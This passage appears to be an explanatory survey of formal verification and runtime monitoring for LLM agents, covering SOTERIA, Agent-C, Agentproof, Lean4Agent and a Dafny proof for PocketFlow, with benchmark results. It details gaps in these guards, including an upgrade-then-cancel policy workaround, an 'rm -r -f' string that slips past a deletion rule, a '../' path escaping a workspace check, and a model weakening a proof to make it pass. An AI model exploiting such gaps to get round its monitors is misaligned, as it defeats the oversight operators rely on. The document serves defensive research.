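Standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding recur across many requests. SOTERIA turns each one into a sub-plan with its own contract and proof. A plan for "cancel my reservation and refund me" can then call the cancelling and refunding sub-plans as it would call tools. The verifier checks that each sub-plan's precondition holds where the main plan calls it, then assumes the postcondition without re-examining the stages inside.

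On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a fully verified plan on 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Nearly half of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt, compared with 23.3 percent of those without. The median plan length fell from 11 stages to 8. The remaining failures were also easier to fix because they were mostly syntax errors, whereas many plans without sub-plans kept breaking a policy rule and needed a redesign.

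The library can be reused within a domain. For example, any airline request that involves a cancellation can use the same sub-plan. If the cancellation policy changed, that sub-plan would need a new proof, but the plans that call it could stay the same as long as its contract did not change.

### From the plan to the tool calls

A second component, the executor, carries out the plan. It is also a language model and may depart from the plan. By default, SOTERIA shows the executor a worklist, a flowchart of the remaining steps that shrinks as results arrive. For example, if Hours-Diff returns 26, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears.

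The executor can still choose any tool, so a monitor checks each call against the contracts and formulas. If the executor tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and tells the executor to call No-Flown first. The monitor evaluates the formulas on the recorded trace without a solver and adds very little time.

He and colleagues also describe a strict mode, which allows only the calls in the plan. Suppose the customer asks the agent to cancel RES123 and look up RES456, but the plan covers only the cancellation. Strict mode would block the lookup even though it breaks no rule, while the default mode would allow it.

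### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and other software. They used four models and compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against written rules.

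SOTERIA had 100 percent conformance for every model on every benchmark, while no other system exceeded 93 percent. It had the highest safe success in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The table compares SOTERIA with the unguarded agent. The unguarded agent's first figure is the percentage of tasks completed, and its second is safe success. For SOTERIA, the two are equal.

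| Model | Airline: unguarded | Airline: SOTERIA | Retail: unguarded | Retail: SOTERIA | Toolathlon: unguarded | Toolathlon: SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 → 34.0 | 60.0 | 27.2 → 20.2 | 35.1 | 11.6 → 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 → 28.0 | 62.0 | 37.7 → 34.2 | 45.6 | 14.0 → 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 → 30.0 | 70.0 | 38.6 → 31.6 | 56.1 | 16.3 → 4.7 | 9.3 |
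| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 → 52.0 | 88.0 | 53.5 → 46.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 → 11.6 | 18.6 |

The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 in retail. Without a guard, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one. When given SOTERIA's plan, it made the change in all of them. The plan seems to have helped mainly by prompting the agent to act, which an unverified plan might also have done.

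The unguarded score for Opus was also unusually low. Where a model had a low reasoning setting, He and colleagues used it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an unguarded safe success rate of 76.5 percent on the original τ-bench retail tasks. The experiments used different benchmark versions and rule encodings, but the gap suggests that a better-configured Opus would gain less from SOTERIA.

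On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with SOTERIA, while Haiku went from 7 to 4. Safe success still rose, because most of the unguarded completions had broken a rule. Completions may have fallen because the agent writes its Toolathlon plan before it has seen any files, whereas in the customer-service tasks it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

That replanning makes SOTERIA expensive in conversations. The average cost of an airline task rose from $0.031 to $0.125 for GPT-5.4-mini, and from $0.318 to $0.796 for Opus. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost for Opus fell from $0.972 to $0.431. He et al. attribute the drop to fewer wasted steps.

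Most of these results come from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated only the airline experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, running it five times with three planning retries instead of eight to save money. SOTERIA averaged 50.8 percent safe success and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap was ten points in the main experiment. The smaller retry budget may partly explain why the gap shrank, but SOTERIA's advantage over a simple monitor is uncertain for this model.

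### How much the proofs contributed

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the airline tasks. The table shows safe success, with total violations in brackets.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% (13) | 32% (27) |
| Plus verification | 46% (10) | 32% (24) |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% (12) | 38% (22) |
| Plus monitor | 60% (0) | 62% (0) |

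Verification alone added two points for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for Gemini. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans had a complete proof, but the agent still broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks because the executor could depart from the plan. The monitor eliminated the violations and produced the largest rise in safe success.

The experiment doesn't show how the monitor would perform with an unverified plan or no plan. Those comparisons would show whether the proofs are worth producing. The case for them is strongest for liveness rules, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking. On Toolathlon, for example, the agent must read a file back after writing it. Before anything is written, SOTERIA can reject a plan that omits this step, and it also checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

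### What 100 percent conformance means

He and colleagues measure conformance against the same formulas that the monitor enforces by blocking any call that would break one. A score of 100 percent on safety rules therefore mainly confirms that the monitor works as designed. The same score on liveness rules is more informative, because blocking alone could not have produced it. Neither score shows that the agent followed the airline's written policy, since the formulas may not match it.

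The published airline formulas have several gaps. The table lists calls that the policy forbids and the 24 formulas allow.

| Policy | Formula | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons | The booking has insurance | An insured customer cancels after a change of mind |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is $100 or $50 per passenger | $100 per passenger for a delay |
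| Compensation for a delay requires the customer to have changed or cancelled the booking | None | A payment to a customer who has done neither |
| The customer must explicitly agree to any change | None | A change without the customer's agreement |

Tool contracts could not close the first three gaps, because a precondition covers only the inputs to a single call. He et al. left out the confirmation rule because they formalised only rules that a monitor can check from tool calls, and the customer's "yes" is in the conversation. This rule still matters a great deal in practice, since the unguarded agent in Yu et al.'s experiment often broke it.

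The 24 formulas also fail to rule out a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. In their example, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business tickets can be cancelled at any time. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and called No-Flown, the whole sequence would have counted as conformant.

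Toolathlon has similar problems. One formula is meant to prevent destructive deletion from the command line, but it matches only a few exact strings such as "rm -rf", so the equivalent command "rm -r -f reports" would pass.

Some formulas are also stricter than necessary, which affects the comparison with other systems. An agent that read the flight dates and correctly concluded that the customer had not flown would still break the rule if it did not call No-Flown. The unguarded agents' violations may therefore include skipped steps that caused no harm. Raw completion avoids this problem, and on that measure SOTERIA's lead over the best alternative in the airline domain ranged from zero for GPT-5.4-mini to 18 points for Opus.

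Formalising the rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. Most of that time went into reading the policy and checking the language model's draft. But during the audit mentioned earlier, He and colleagues corrected faulty formulas and added missing ones. They evaluated the final rules on the same tasks they had used to adjust them, so new tasks might expose further errors. The gaps above remained even after the audit.

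Safe success is more informative than conformance because it also requires the final database to be correct. An unjustified payment would usually fail that test even if it satisfied the formulas. But a company that deploys an agent has no correct database to compare against, so it would have to rely on the formulas.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a simpler kind of runtime monitor. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent attempts a financial transaction (the trigger) above a certain amount (the condition), the system asks the user to confirm it (the response). The paper applies such rules to agents that write code, robots in simulated homes and self-driving cars.

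When He and colleagues translated their airline formulas into AgentSpec's format, conformance ranged from 62 to 86 percent, depending on the model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports 65 to 79 percent on the original airline tasks with three smaller models. It attributes the shortfall partly to AgentSpec's inability to express conditions on the data behind a tool, such as who owns an order. In both cases, researchers with a competing system wrote the AgentSpec rules, so AgentSpec's own developers might have done better.

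Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is writing a tool call. With an open-weight model, it can regenerate a single argument that would break a rule. Commercial models do not expose enough of their internal probabilities for this, so Agent-C rejects the whole call and has the model generate another. Its solver checks whether the trace so far, with the new call added, could still be part of some compliant run.

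Agent-C also had 100 percent conformance, measured against its own rules, without a verified plan. Safe success rose slightly for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5 to 80.5 percent in retail and from 42.0 to 43.5 percent in airline. The gains were larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B went from 25.5 to 53.3 percent in retail. Tasks with this model took 44 percent longer on average than without a guard.

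Agent-C handles the confirmation rule that SOTERIA omits. Its developers added a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace, so a formula can require that record before a change. The record is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the conversation, though, because the agent decides when to call the tool.

The strongest available evidence that a monitor can give full conformance and better results without a plan comes from Agent-C. He and colleagues did not include Agent-C in their experiments, and nobody else has compared it directly with SOTERIA.

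## Checking agent workflows across several frameworks

SOTERIA's agent writes a new plan for every request. Many developers instead write the plan once, as a workflow graph, a fixed map of the steps an agent can take and the branches between them. They build the graph with an orchestration framework, a software library that runs it and calls the language model when a step needs one. Examples include LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). If one program could read the graphs from all of these frameworks, it could run the same checks on an agent for travel and an agent for hiring, without anyone encoding airline rules first.

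### One graph from four frameworks

The frameworks describe their graphs in different ways. In LangGraph, a developer adds each node and edge explicitly. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and derives their order from a setting. AutoGen puts agents in a group chat, where the rule for who speaks next determines the edges. In ADK, developers nest agents inside sequential, parallel and loop constructs, which form a tree.

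*Agentproof* has an extractor for each framework that turns these descriptions into one kind of graph, so later checks work the same way regardless of which framework the workflow came from. Every node has a type, such as tool, language model, human or router (a step that picks a branch), and tool nodes also list the tools they call. The paper reports that describing an eight-node email workflow for the model checker SPIN takes about 60 lines of hand-written code, while extraction takes one function call.

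Six structural checks then run on the graph. Three test whether execution can reach every exit, whether every reachable node leads to an exit, and whether any node is a dead end. The other three check that routers have conditional edges, that tool nodes name their tools and, if the developer asks for it, that the graph contains a human step. Specialists in business-process software have long verified similar properties.

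When a check fails, the program returns a witness, a path that shows the fault. In one example, a developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal-priority emails to the sending step. The witness runs from the start through the classifier and the router to the drafting step, where it stops. A runtime monitor would miss this fault unless a normal-priority email sent the agent down that path.

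### A workflow with a way around approval

Suppose the developer of the office email agent wanted a manager to approve outgoing emails, but later added a shortcut for urgent ones:

| Node | Type | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| start | entry | find |
| find | tool (Find) | triage |
| triage | router | send if urgent, otherwise human_approval |
| human_approval | human | send if yes, end if no |
| send | tool (Send) | end |
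| end | exit | none |

This graph passes all six checks. It contains a human node, and the default check only tests whether one is present. The introductory example on *Agentproof*'s package page also uses this check.

A stricter check is optional. The developer names a set of sensitive tools, here just Send, and the program tests whether every path to one of them goes through a human node. Let H be the human nodes of graph G, and V the nodes that call a sensitive tool. The condition is:

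Reach(G − H, start) ∩ V = ∅

In words, once the human nodes are gone, no sensitive tool should be reachable from the start. The program deletes human_approval and explores the rest. From start it reaches find, then triage, then send. Since send calls a sensitive tool, the check fails and returns this path:

start → find → triage → send

If the developer routes urgent emails to human_approval as well, the search stops at triage and the check passes.

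Passing this check guarantees much less than the email agent's approval rule did, because the graph does not record the recipient, the text or the manager's answer. If the developer had mistakenly connected the "no" answer to the send step, every path would still include a human, so the check would pass. It would also pass if the send step could repeat, so that one approval covered a hundred emails.

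The check can also raise false alarms, because it ignores the conditions on edges. If the shortcut applied only to recipients inside the company, which the policy allows, the program would still return the same path. It may misidentify which nodes are human. For LangGraph, the extractor looks for the word "human" in a node's name, so it would treat a node called manager_approval as a language-model step.

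Developers can add temporal rules in a small language with seven forms, such as "this tool never runs" or "after *a*, *b* must follow within *k* steps". But the language has no operators for the past, and it allows negation only in rules that ban an event outright, so a developer cannot simply write "no Send until Approve". One of the paper's sample policies, labelled "Deploy approval", reads:

deploy → F approve

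This rule puts approval *after* deployment. Under the paper's definition of this form, the rule is violated only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves also passes. The rule is under-constrained, even though the language's designers wrote it.

### Defects, speed and real code

The paper's test set has 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural faults: two of these had dead ends, and another, a brainstorming group, could never stop. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and built in typical faults, so the results show that the program can find such faults but not how common they are.

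Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step, but it is unclear how many needed one. The paper reports one false positive and a precision of 75 percent, excluding findings classed as arguable, which implies three clear defects and six arguable ones. Whether a workflow needs human approval depends on what it does, and often cannot be determined from the graph alone.

The structural checks are fast enough, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, which is far larger than any workflow in the test set.

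Extraction is the harder part. *Agentproof* validated its extractors on 27 test cases that use simplified stand-ins for framework objects. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses real code from five frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and recognises 143 framework-specific constructs. It succeeded on 59 of 60 sampled GitHub projects, while an existing tool, Agentic Radar, failed on 29. In a larger collection of 5,399 projects, it flagged 238 in which text from a prompt might influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends data out or runs commands. These are possible paths through the code, since the graph includes every transfer the program permits.

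### Contracts for workflow steps

A workflow with no dead ends can still have a step that relies on information no earlier step produced. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean 4 to check for such faults. A language model reads each step's instruction and writes preconditions and postconditions for the step, much like a tool contract. Lean then checks that the earlier steps establish every precondition.

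One example workflow answers questions about research papers. Its find_evidence step returns a list of *snippets*, each with a text and a source. The next step, compose_answer, requires a *summary* and *passages* with page numbers. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, but no earlier step produces passages or a summary. Lean reports the missing condition before the workflow runs.

The proof depends on an assumption that Wang, Huang and colleagues call LLMExec. It holds that if a step's preconditions are true, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions become true. For a step *s* and the facts Π known before it:

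Π ⊨ pre(s) ⇒ ∃Π′ : Π′ = LLM(s, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post(s)

Lean therefore proves that the steps fit together if each one works, but not that the model will find the evidence or fix the bug.

The Lean code states this assumption as an axiom about every possible step, which is risky because the axiom could be false. If the annotations require a result to be both a whole number and a list, no such result exists, but the axiom implies that one does. Lean can prove anything from a false axiom, so somebody has to rule out contradictory postconditions separately.

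After a run, the system tests the assumption against the trace. Lean evaluates conditions with an exact definition, Python programs check others, such as whether a web address works, and a language model assesses the rest. Of 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows, 158 needed the language model. Each check covers only one run, so it is closer to testing than to proof.

Postconditions can also be weak. In one run, an agent tried to fix a bug in the web framework Django. For the step that verifies the fix, the only postcondition the system could check at run time was that the agent had written down some evidence. Lean confirmed that the text was not empty. The system rejected the step because two of the benchmark's tests still failed.

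Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, 34 of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change whether any workflow passed. However, a condition can accurately reflect an instruction and still require very little, as in the Django example.

### The effect on task results

To see whether the proofs matter in practice, Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the Lean check and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

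| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

With only three workflows on each side, a single unusually bad one could account for much of a gap. The passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops, so they may have been better for several reasons.

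The repair experiments are more convincing because they change one workflow and leave the rest alone. In one failing software workflow, each step ran without access to the earlier conversation, and Lean reported that the testing step lacked information about the fix. When the researchers gave the steps access to the conversation, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52 to 62 percent, and GLM-5's from 48 to 60 percent. A repair to a paper-reading workflow raised GLM-5 from 22 to 43 percent. These are only three before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that the reported faults reduced performance.

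When asked to rate the workflows, GPT-5.5 did not reliably find the faults that Lean found. Its ratings matched Lean's results fairly well on the paper-reading workflows, but it gave the failing software workflows higher scores on average than the passing ones.

Wang, Huang and colleagues also built LeanEvolve, which rewrites a workflow after a failed run. It added 7.5 percentage points on the software problems, but the system saw the benchmark's test results before trying the same problem again, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt with feedback. On 20 paper questions without such feedback, workflows rewritten using the trace checks solved one to two more questions (about seven percentage points) than workflows rewritten by a language model alone. A follow-up, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), uses the same library to reward individual steps during training.

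### Which properties carry over

Both projects offer checks that work in any domain, but they differ in how much a person must supply first:

| Property | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|
| No dead ends, and every node leads to an exit | Nothing |
| No step reads a variable that nothing has written | Nothing |
| Each step receives the data fields it expects | Step contracts, which a model can draft from the instructions |
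| A human step comes before every destructive tool | A list of destructive tools and a reliable way to recognise human steps |
| Personal data is anonymised within three steps | The tools involved and the time limit |
| Answer options are judged independently | A rule about multiple-choice questions |

Structural checks that need no extra input may also find the fewest problems. All the workflows in Wang, Huang and colleagues' experiment had passed the workflow format's own structural checker, yet their results differed widely. They note that advanced language models seldom make structural mistakes. A dead end can also be deliberate, for example when a workflow is meant to halt after an error.

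Requiring approval before destructive steps is more useful and needs little domain knowledge. A default list could include tools that send data out, change files or run commands, which are risky almost anywhere. But it would probably miss a tool that records a mortgage decision, which looks like any other database update, so someone who knows the business would have to add it.

More specific rules can conflict between domains. The failing software workflow needed its steps to see the earlier conversation. In a workflow for multiple-choice questions, however, the same access caused the fault, because the model's verdict on option A could influence its verdict on option B. Lean detected this only because somebody had written a rule that options must be judged independently. Such rules about the whole workflow accounted for many of the failures. Of 40 paper-reading workflows, 21 failed the full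 check, but only 8 failed once the researchers removed these rules.

### Agents without a complete graph

Dantas and colleagues point out that static methods need a finite graph written in advance, but most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a guide for developers, says that a loop of reasoning and tool calls does not require a durable graph. A main reason to build one is that the work must pause for a human reviewer.

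A developer can still draw such a loop as a graph. For the email agent, the graph would have a model node with edges to Find, Approve and Send, and edges back from each. The stricter approval check would then return the path start → model → send, even for an agent that always asks for approval first. The warning is justified because nothing prevents the call, but every agent built this way would get it. Putting a human step in front of all the tools would remove the warning, but a manager would then have to approve every document search.

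Attaching the approval to the tool works better. In an example from Wang, Hou and colleagues, a research agent can hand over to a second agent, whose email tool has a setting that always requires approval. Their analyser records this setting as a node between the agent and the tool, so every route to the tool goes through it, whatever order the agents act in. The analyser can therefore check that approval comes before a destructive step without a complete map of the steps, as long as the framework enforces the setting. Checking that the approved text matches the text sent still requires a trace.

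A complete graph has a similar gap because it doesn't show what happens inside each step. The software workflows in *Lean4Agent* can consist of five steps in a row, but in the published examples the model may make up to 20 tool calls per step through a command shell. The graph contains a step called fix_issue, but not the commands the agent runs there. Some frameworks also let a program add agents or change transitions during a run. After such a change, the earlier result no longer applies and the checker has to run again.

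SOTERIA's plans for each request are one way to deal with the missing graph of the agent's steps. Moon and Varshney's proof is about the framework's own code and doesn't require such a graph.

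## PocketFlow: a proof that holds for any model output

A workflow graph does not show which commands an agent runs inside a step, so Moon and Varshney verify the code that every command has to pass through. Their example is PocketFlow, a very small open-source agent framework, and they believe theirs is the first deductive verification of any such framework.

PocketFlow is 100 lines long, according to its documentation. Developers build an agent as a graph. Each node returns a label when it finishes, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Frameworks such as LangChain and LangGraph contain a similar dispatch loop, surrounded by far more code.

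### The model as an unknown

Moon and Varshney treat the language model as a procedure with no body, an approach verification researchers call "havoc". In PocketFlow, the procedure can return four kinds of action.

The framework answers each request with a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if it refuses, a "no effect" event. PocketFlow's policy limits these events. The agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a fixed number of steps. In the main theorem, these rules become conditions on the framework's records that hold in every state of every run:

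∀j < |read_paths| : StartsWith(read_paths[j], workspace_root)

∀j < |tool_calls| : tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools

step_count ≤ max_steps

The model remains free to request a file outside the workspace. The theorem says that no such request ever leads to a read.

### Two actions and one forbidden state

The proof links a short abstract specification of the framework, which is easy to check for safety, to a detailed operational model of what the program does. It uses forward-simulation refinement to show that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step that the specification allows.

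Suppose an office agent has only two actions. *ReadPay* opens the salary file, and *SendOut* emails someone outside the company. The company wants no email to go out once the agent has read the salaries. The specification has three states: *clean* (the agent has not read the file), *informed* (it has), and *leaked* (it has sent an email since reading the file). The forbidden state is *leaked*. These are the steps the specification allows:

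| State | Action | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | ReadPay | file read | informed |
| clean | SendOut | email sent | clean |
| informed | ReadPay | file read | informed |
| informed | SendOut | no effect | informed |

The agent starts in *clean*, and no row leads to *leaked*. By induction, no sequence of actions of any length can reach *leaked*.

The program has no variable called "informed". Suppose it keeps a log and, before sending any email, searches the log for a file read. The proof links the two descriptions by pairing each log with a state. A log with no file read is paired with *clean*, one with a file read but no later email with *informed*, and one with a file read and a later email with *leaked*.

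Refinement then has three conditions. The program's starting point, an empty log, must match the specification's starting state. Each later step must also have a match. Let *s* be a state of the specification and *p* a state of the program, let R pair matching states and Q matching events, and write *a/e* for an action *a* that produces event *e*:

R(s, p) ∧ p –a/e→ p′ ⇒ ∃s′, d : s –a/d→ s′ ∧ R(s′, p′) ∧ Q(d, e)

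In words, if the states match and the program takes a step, the specification must allow a step with the same action, a matching event *d* and a matching next state. Finally, whenever the specification's step obeys the policy, the program's step must obey it too. This rules out misleading pairings, such as matching a sent email with "no effect".

Now suppose a programmer saves time by checking only the last entry in the log, and the program also logs its refusals. The agent reads the salary file and tries to send an email. The last entry is a file read, so the program refuses and logs the refusal. When the agent tries again, the last entry is a refusal, so the program sends the email. The specification has no step from *informed* that sends an email, so the match fails and Dafny rejects the proof. A test in which the agent gives up after one refusal would miss this fault.

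If all three conditions hold, the program is safe too. For any run of the program, the same actions take the specification through a corresponding run, because each step has a match. The specification is safe for every sequence of actions, so its run is safe, and therefore the program's run is too.

### Replacing the model

The guarantee still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the action type, the tools and the policy stay the same, because the model affects this argument only through the actions it requests. It may choose them at random, learn from earlier refusals or try to deceive its operators, but the result is still a sequence of actions that the proof covers.

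In the abstract on the ICML conference site, Moon and Varshney describe the guarantee as covering "every possible AI output". Their revised paper refers instead to typed action values, which is more accurate, because a language model produces text that a parser has to turn into an action. The proof doesn't cover the parser. If the parser parses a request incorrectly, the agent may do something nobody intended, but the framework still applies the policy to the resulting action. The parser would defeat the guarantee if it caused effects of its own, for example by running part of the model's text as code.

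The harm that remains possible does depend on the model. A more persuasive model can do more damage with an email that the rules permit.

### What the rules can express

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. Spending limits, bans on deleting files and lists of permitted network addresses all qualify. The email agent's approval rule also qualifies if the framework records each recipient, text and answer from the manager. The truth or usefulness of a permitted message does not qualify. Liveness properties such as the archiving rule do not qualify either, because the policy checks one step at a time.

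PocketFlow's three rules are fairly weak. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, so if Send is listed, the agent can send any text to anybody. The path rule may also have a gap, if StartsWith compares plain text, as its name suggests. With /work as the workspace, the path /work/../private/pay.txt would then pass, even though the two dots lead out of the folder. To close this gap, the framework would have to resolve each path before checking it.

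### How language models wrote the proof

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline of language models to write the specification, the operational model and the refinement proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing and reasoning. Dafny suits this approach. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that language models wrote verified code successfully 82 percent of the time in Dafny, compared with 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A more recent system, *DafnyProver*, reached 92.7 percent on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny verification problems.

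The pipeline is itself a PocketFlow workflow with seven phases. It takes the code of one workflow, maps the nodes and edges, and writes an interface contract describing the types of data each node handles. It then derives the safety property, builds the model of the program and writes the proof. After several checks on the specification, Dafny attempts to verify the result. If verification fails, the pipeline classifies the fault and tries to repair the proof.

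Repairs may change only the proof file, since a language model could otherwise make a proof succeed by weakening what it has to prove. Other projects have similar safeguards. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses a program that compares versions of the code and stops the model from changing the logic it is meant to verify. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a human supervises Claude Code through a ten-step workflow that locks the contract at the second step.

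A locked specification can still be worthless if it only restates the code. Suppose the code for Send never checks for approval. A language model that has read this code might write the specification "when the agent calls Send, the email goes out". The proof would succeed, but it wouldn't show that the email had been approved.

To prevent this, Moon and Varshney put an information barrier in the pipeline. The step that derives the safety property never sees the code. It receives only the interface contract and a fixed template of properties, which has fields for file reads, tool calls and the number of steps. Later steps see the code but cannot weaken the property. In information theory, the barrier amounts to:

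MI(P; C | R, θ) = 0

Here MI is mutual information, P the property, C the code, R the contract and template together, and θ the model's weights. Once R and θ are fixed, the property carries no further information about the code.

This is a weaker condition than complete ignorance of the code. The pipeline derives the interface contract from the code, so some information passes through R. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, and Opus may have been trained on it, in which case θ contains information about it.

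### Checks, cost and a rule about an empty list

A specification must pass three checks, or "gates", before the final proof attempt. First, the Dafny code must parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Next, the pipeline removes nearly all of the proof's invariant and empties its lemmas. Dafny must reject what remains, since accepting it would mean the specification is too weak. Finally, a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too.

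Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. To test the barrier, they also let the property-writing step see the code. Every path through the workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny proved every final obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and removing the barrier raised token use by 25 to 56 percent because the model had more to read. They do not report working hours or a price, and they describe no bugs in PocketFlow itself.

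For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification contained a few traces of the code, such as comments that cited source lines, but it was not a tautology.

The document agent exposed a more serious problem. It has a list of documents it may read, *allowed_docs*, and a record of those it has read, *docs_read*, but the template has neither field. With the barrier in place, the language model reused the template's tool fields, with *tool_calls* for documents read and *allowed_tools* for permitted documents. The names were misleading, but the rule still restricted which documents the agent could read.

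Without the barrier, the language model saw that documents and tools were different things, and it left *tool_calls* unchanged at every step. The rule then had nothing to check:

tool_calls = [ ] ⇒ ∀j < |tool_calls| : tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools

Dafny accepted the rule because any statement about every item in an empty list is true. The proof would have succeeded even if the agent had been free to read any document. The specification also passed all three gates, because they test the general structure of the proof, not whether each rule applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the list behind each rule can be non-empty in some reachable state.

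The barrier helped in this case, but with only two workflows and four runs, chance could explain the difference. The underlying fault was that the template did not fit the workflow.

In a larger test, *MAGS* (2026) used a similar pipeline to produce Dafny-verified versions of all 100 terminal programs, but only 82 passed an independent security check. The paper attributes the gap to omissions in the formal description of the programs' behaviour.

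### Whether the proof matches the running code

The proof does not apply to the Python package that PocketFlow's users normally install. Moon and Varshney's pipeline generates a Dafny version of the dispatch loop from PocketFlow's code, and the Dafny compiler turns that version into new Python. A company gets the guarantee only if it runs this compiled version. There is no proof that the compiled version behaves like the original in other respects, so an existing agent would need fresh testing.

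The compiler is also part of the trusted base. Moon and Varshney tested its output with mixed sequences of permitted and forbidden actions, and the compiled program recorded only permitted events. These tests are useful evidence that the compiler works correctly, but they don't prove it.

Developers can easily break the assumption that every outside effect goes through the framework, because PocketFlow has no built-in connections to outside services and developers write their own. If a developer's node contacts a web service directly, the verified loop neither checks nor records the request.

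For this reason, Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework in a sandbox, which restricts a process at the level of the operating system. A sandbox without network access would stop the direct request. But sandboxes have faults too, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain higher privileges. The two protections complement each other, since an agent with a narrow set of actions has fewer ways to run code that exploits such a flaw.

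### New tools and larger frameworks

The general theorem applies to any framework, and a proof about a dispatch loop could in principle cover every agent that uses that loop. But Moon and Varshney's pipeline handles one workflow at a time and writes a specification for each path through it, so each new workflow needs a new run, even on the same framework.

Somebody also has to decide what the rules should be. To cover the approval rule, the email agent would need a record of the manager's answers, action types for Approve and Send that include the recipient and the text, and a policy that connects them. A template for file reads and tool names contains none of this.

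Most agents run on much larger frameworks. A table in PocketFlow's documentation lists CrewAI at 18,000 lines, LangGraph at 37,000 and LangChain at 405,000. These counts come from a competitor, and they probably overstate how hard the larger frameworks would be to verify, because only code that can cause outside effects needs to be behind the verified boundary. But according to the same table, LangChain and CrewAI include many wrappers for particular tools and vendors. Each wrapper is another way to cause outside effects, so engineers would have to route it through the boundary or remove it.

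The proof would also grow, since each kind of action adds cases. Moon and Varshney name LangChain as a possible next target and consider an interface with dozens of action types the real engineering test of their method. Their model leaves out concurrency, which some of PocketFlow's own example agents use. In the salary example, one branch of an agent might check the log and find no file read, then another might open the file before the first sends its email. A proof about one action at a time would not cover this case.

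Some frameworks also change their tools during a run. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) models Pi, a framework in which extensions can register, disable and re-enable tools. In Pi's planning mode, the agent can search and read a task file but cannot change it. PocketFlow's main theorem treats the list of allowed tools as a constant. To cover Pi, the list would have to become part of the state, and the proof would have to show that the agent cannot extend it without permission.

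Coding agents raise a further difficulty because they usually have a shell. The agent in *SWE-MILE* (2026) has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, but it can also do all three through its shell. To work out what the agent did, the researchers had to analyse its shell commands and compare the files before and after each call. A generic shell voids the guarantee, so a company that wanted the guarantee would have to replace the shell with narrower tools and write rules for each one.

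## Commercial tools from AWS and Google

Moon and Varshney's guarantee requires a company to run a verified version of its agent framework. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, instead sells checks that sit between an existing agent and its tools. Google has released a verifier that examines a policy's text without interacting with a running agent.

| Tool | Released | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
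| Automated Reasoning checks (AWS) | Announced December 2024, generally available August 2025 | A language model's written answers |
| Policy in AgentCore (AWS) | Announced December 2025, generally available March 2026 | Each tool call |
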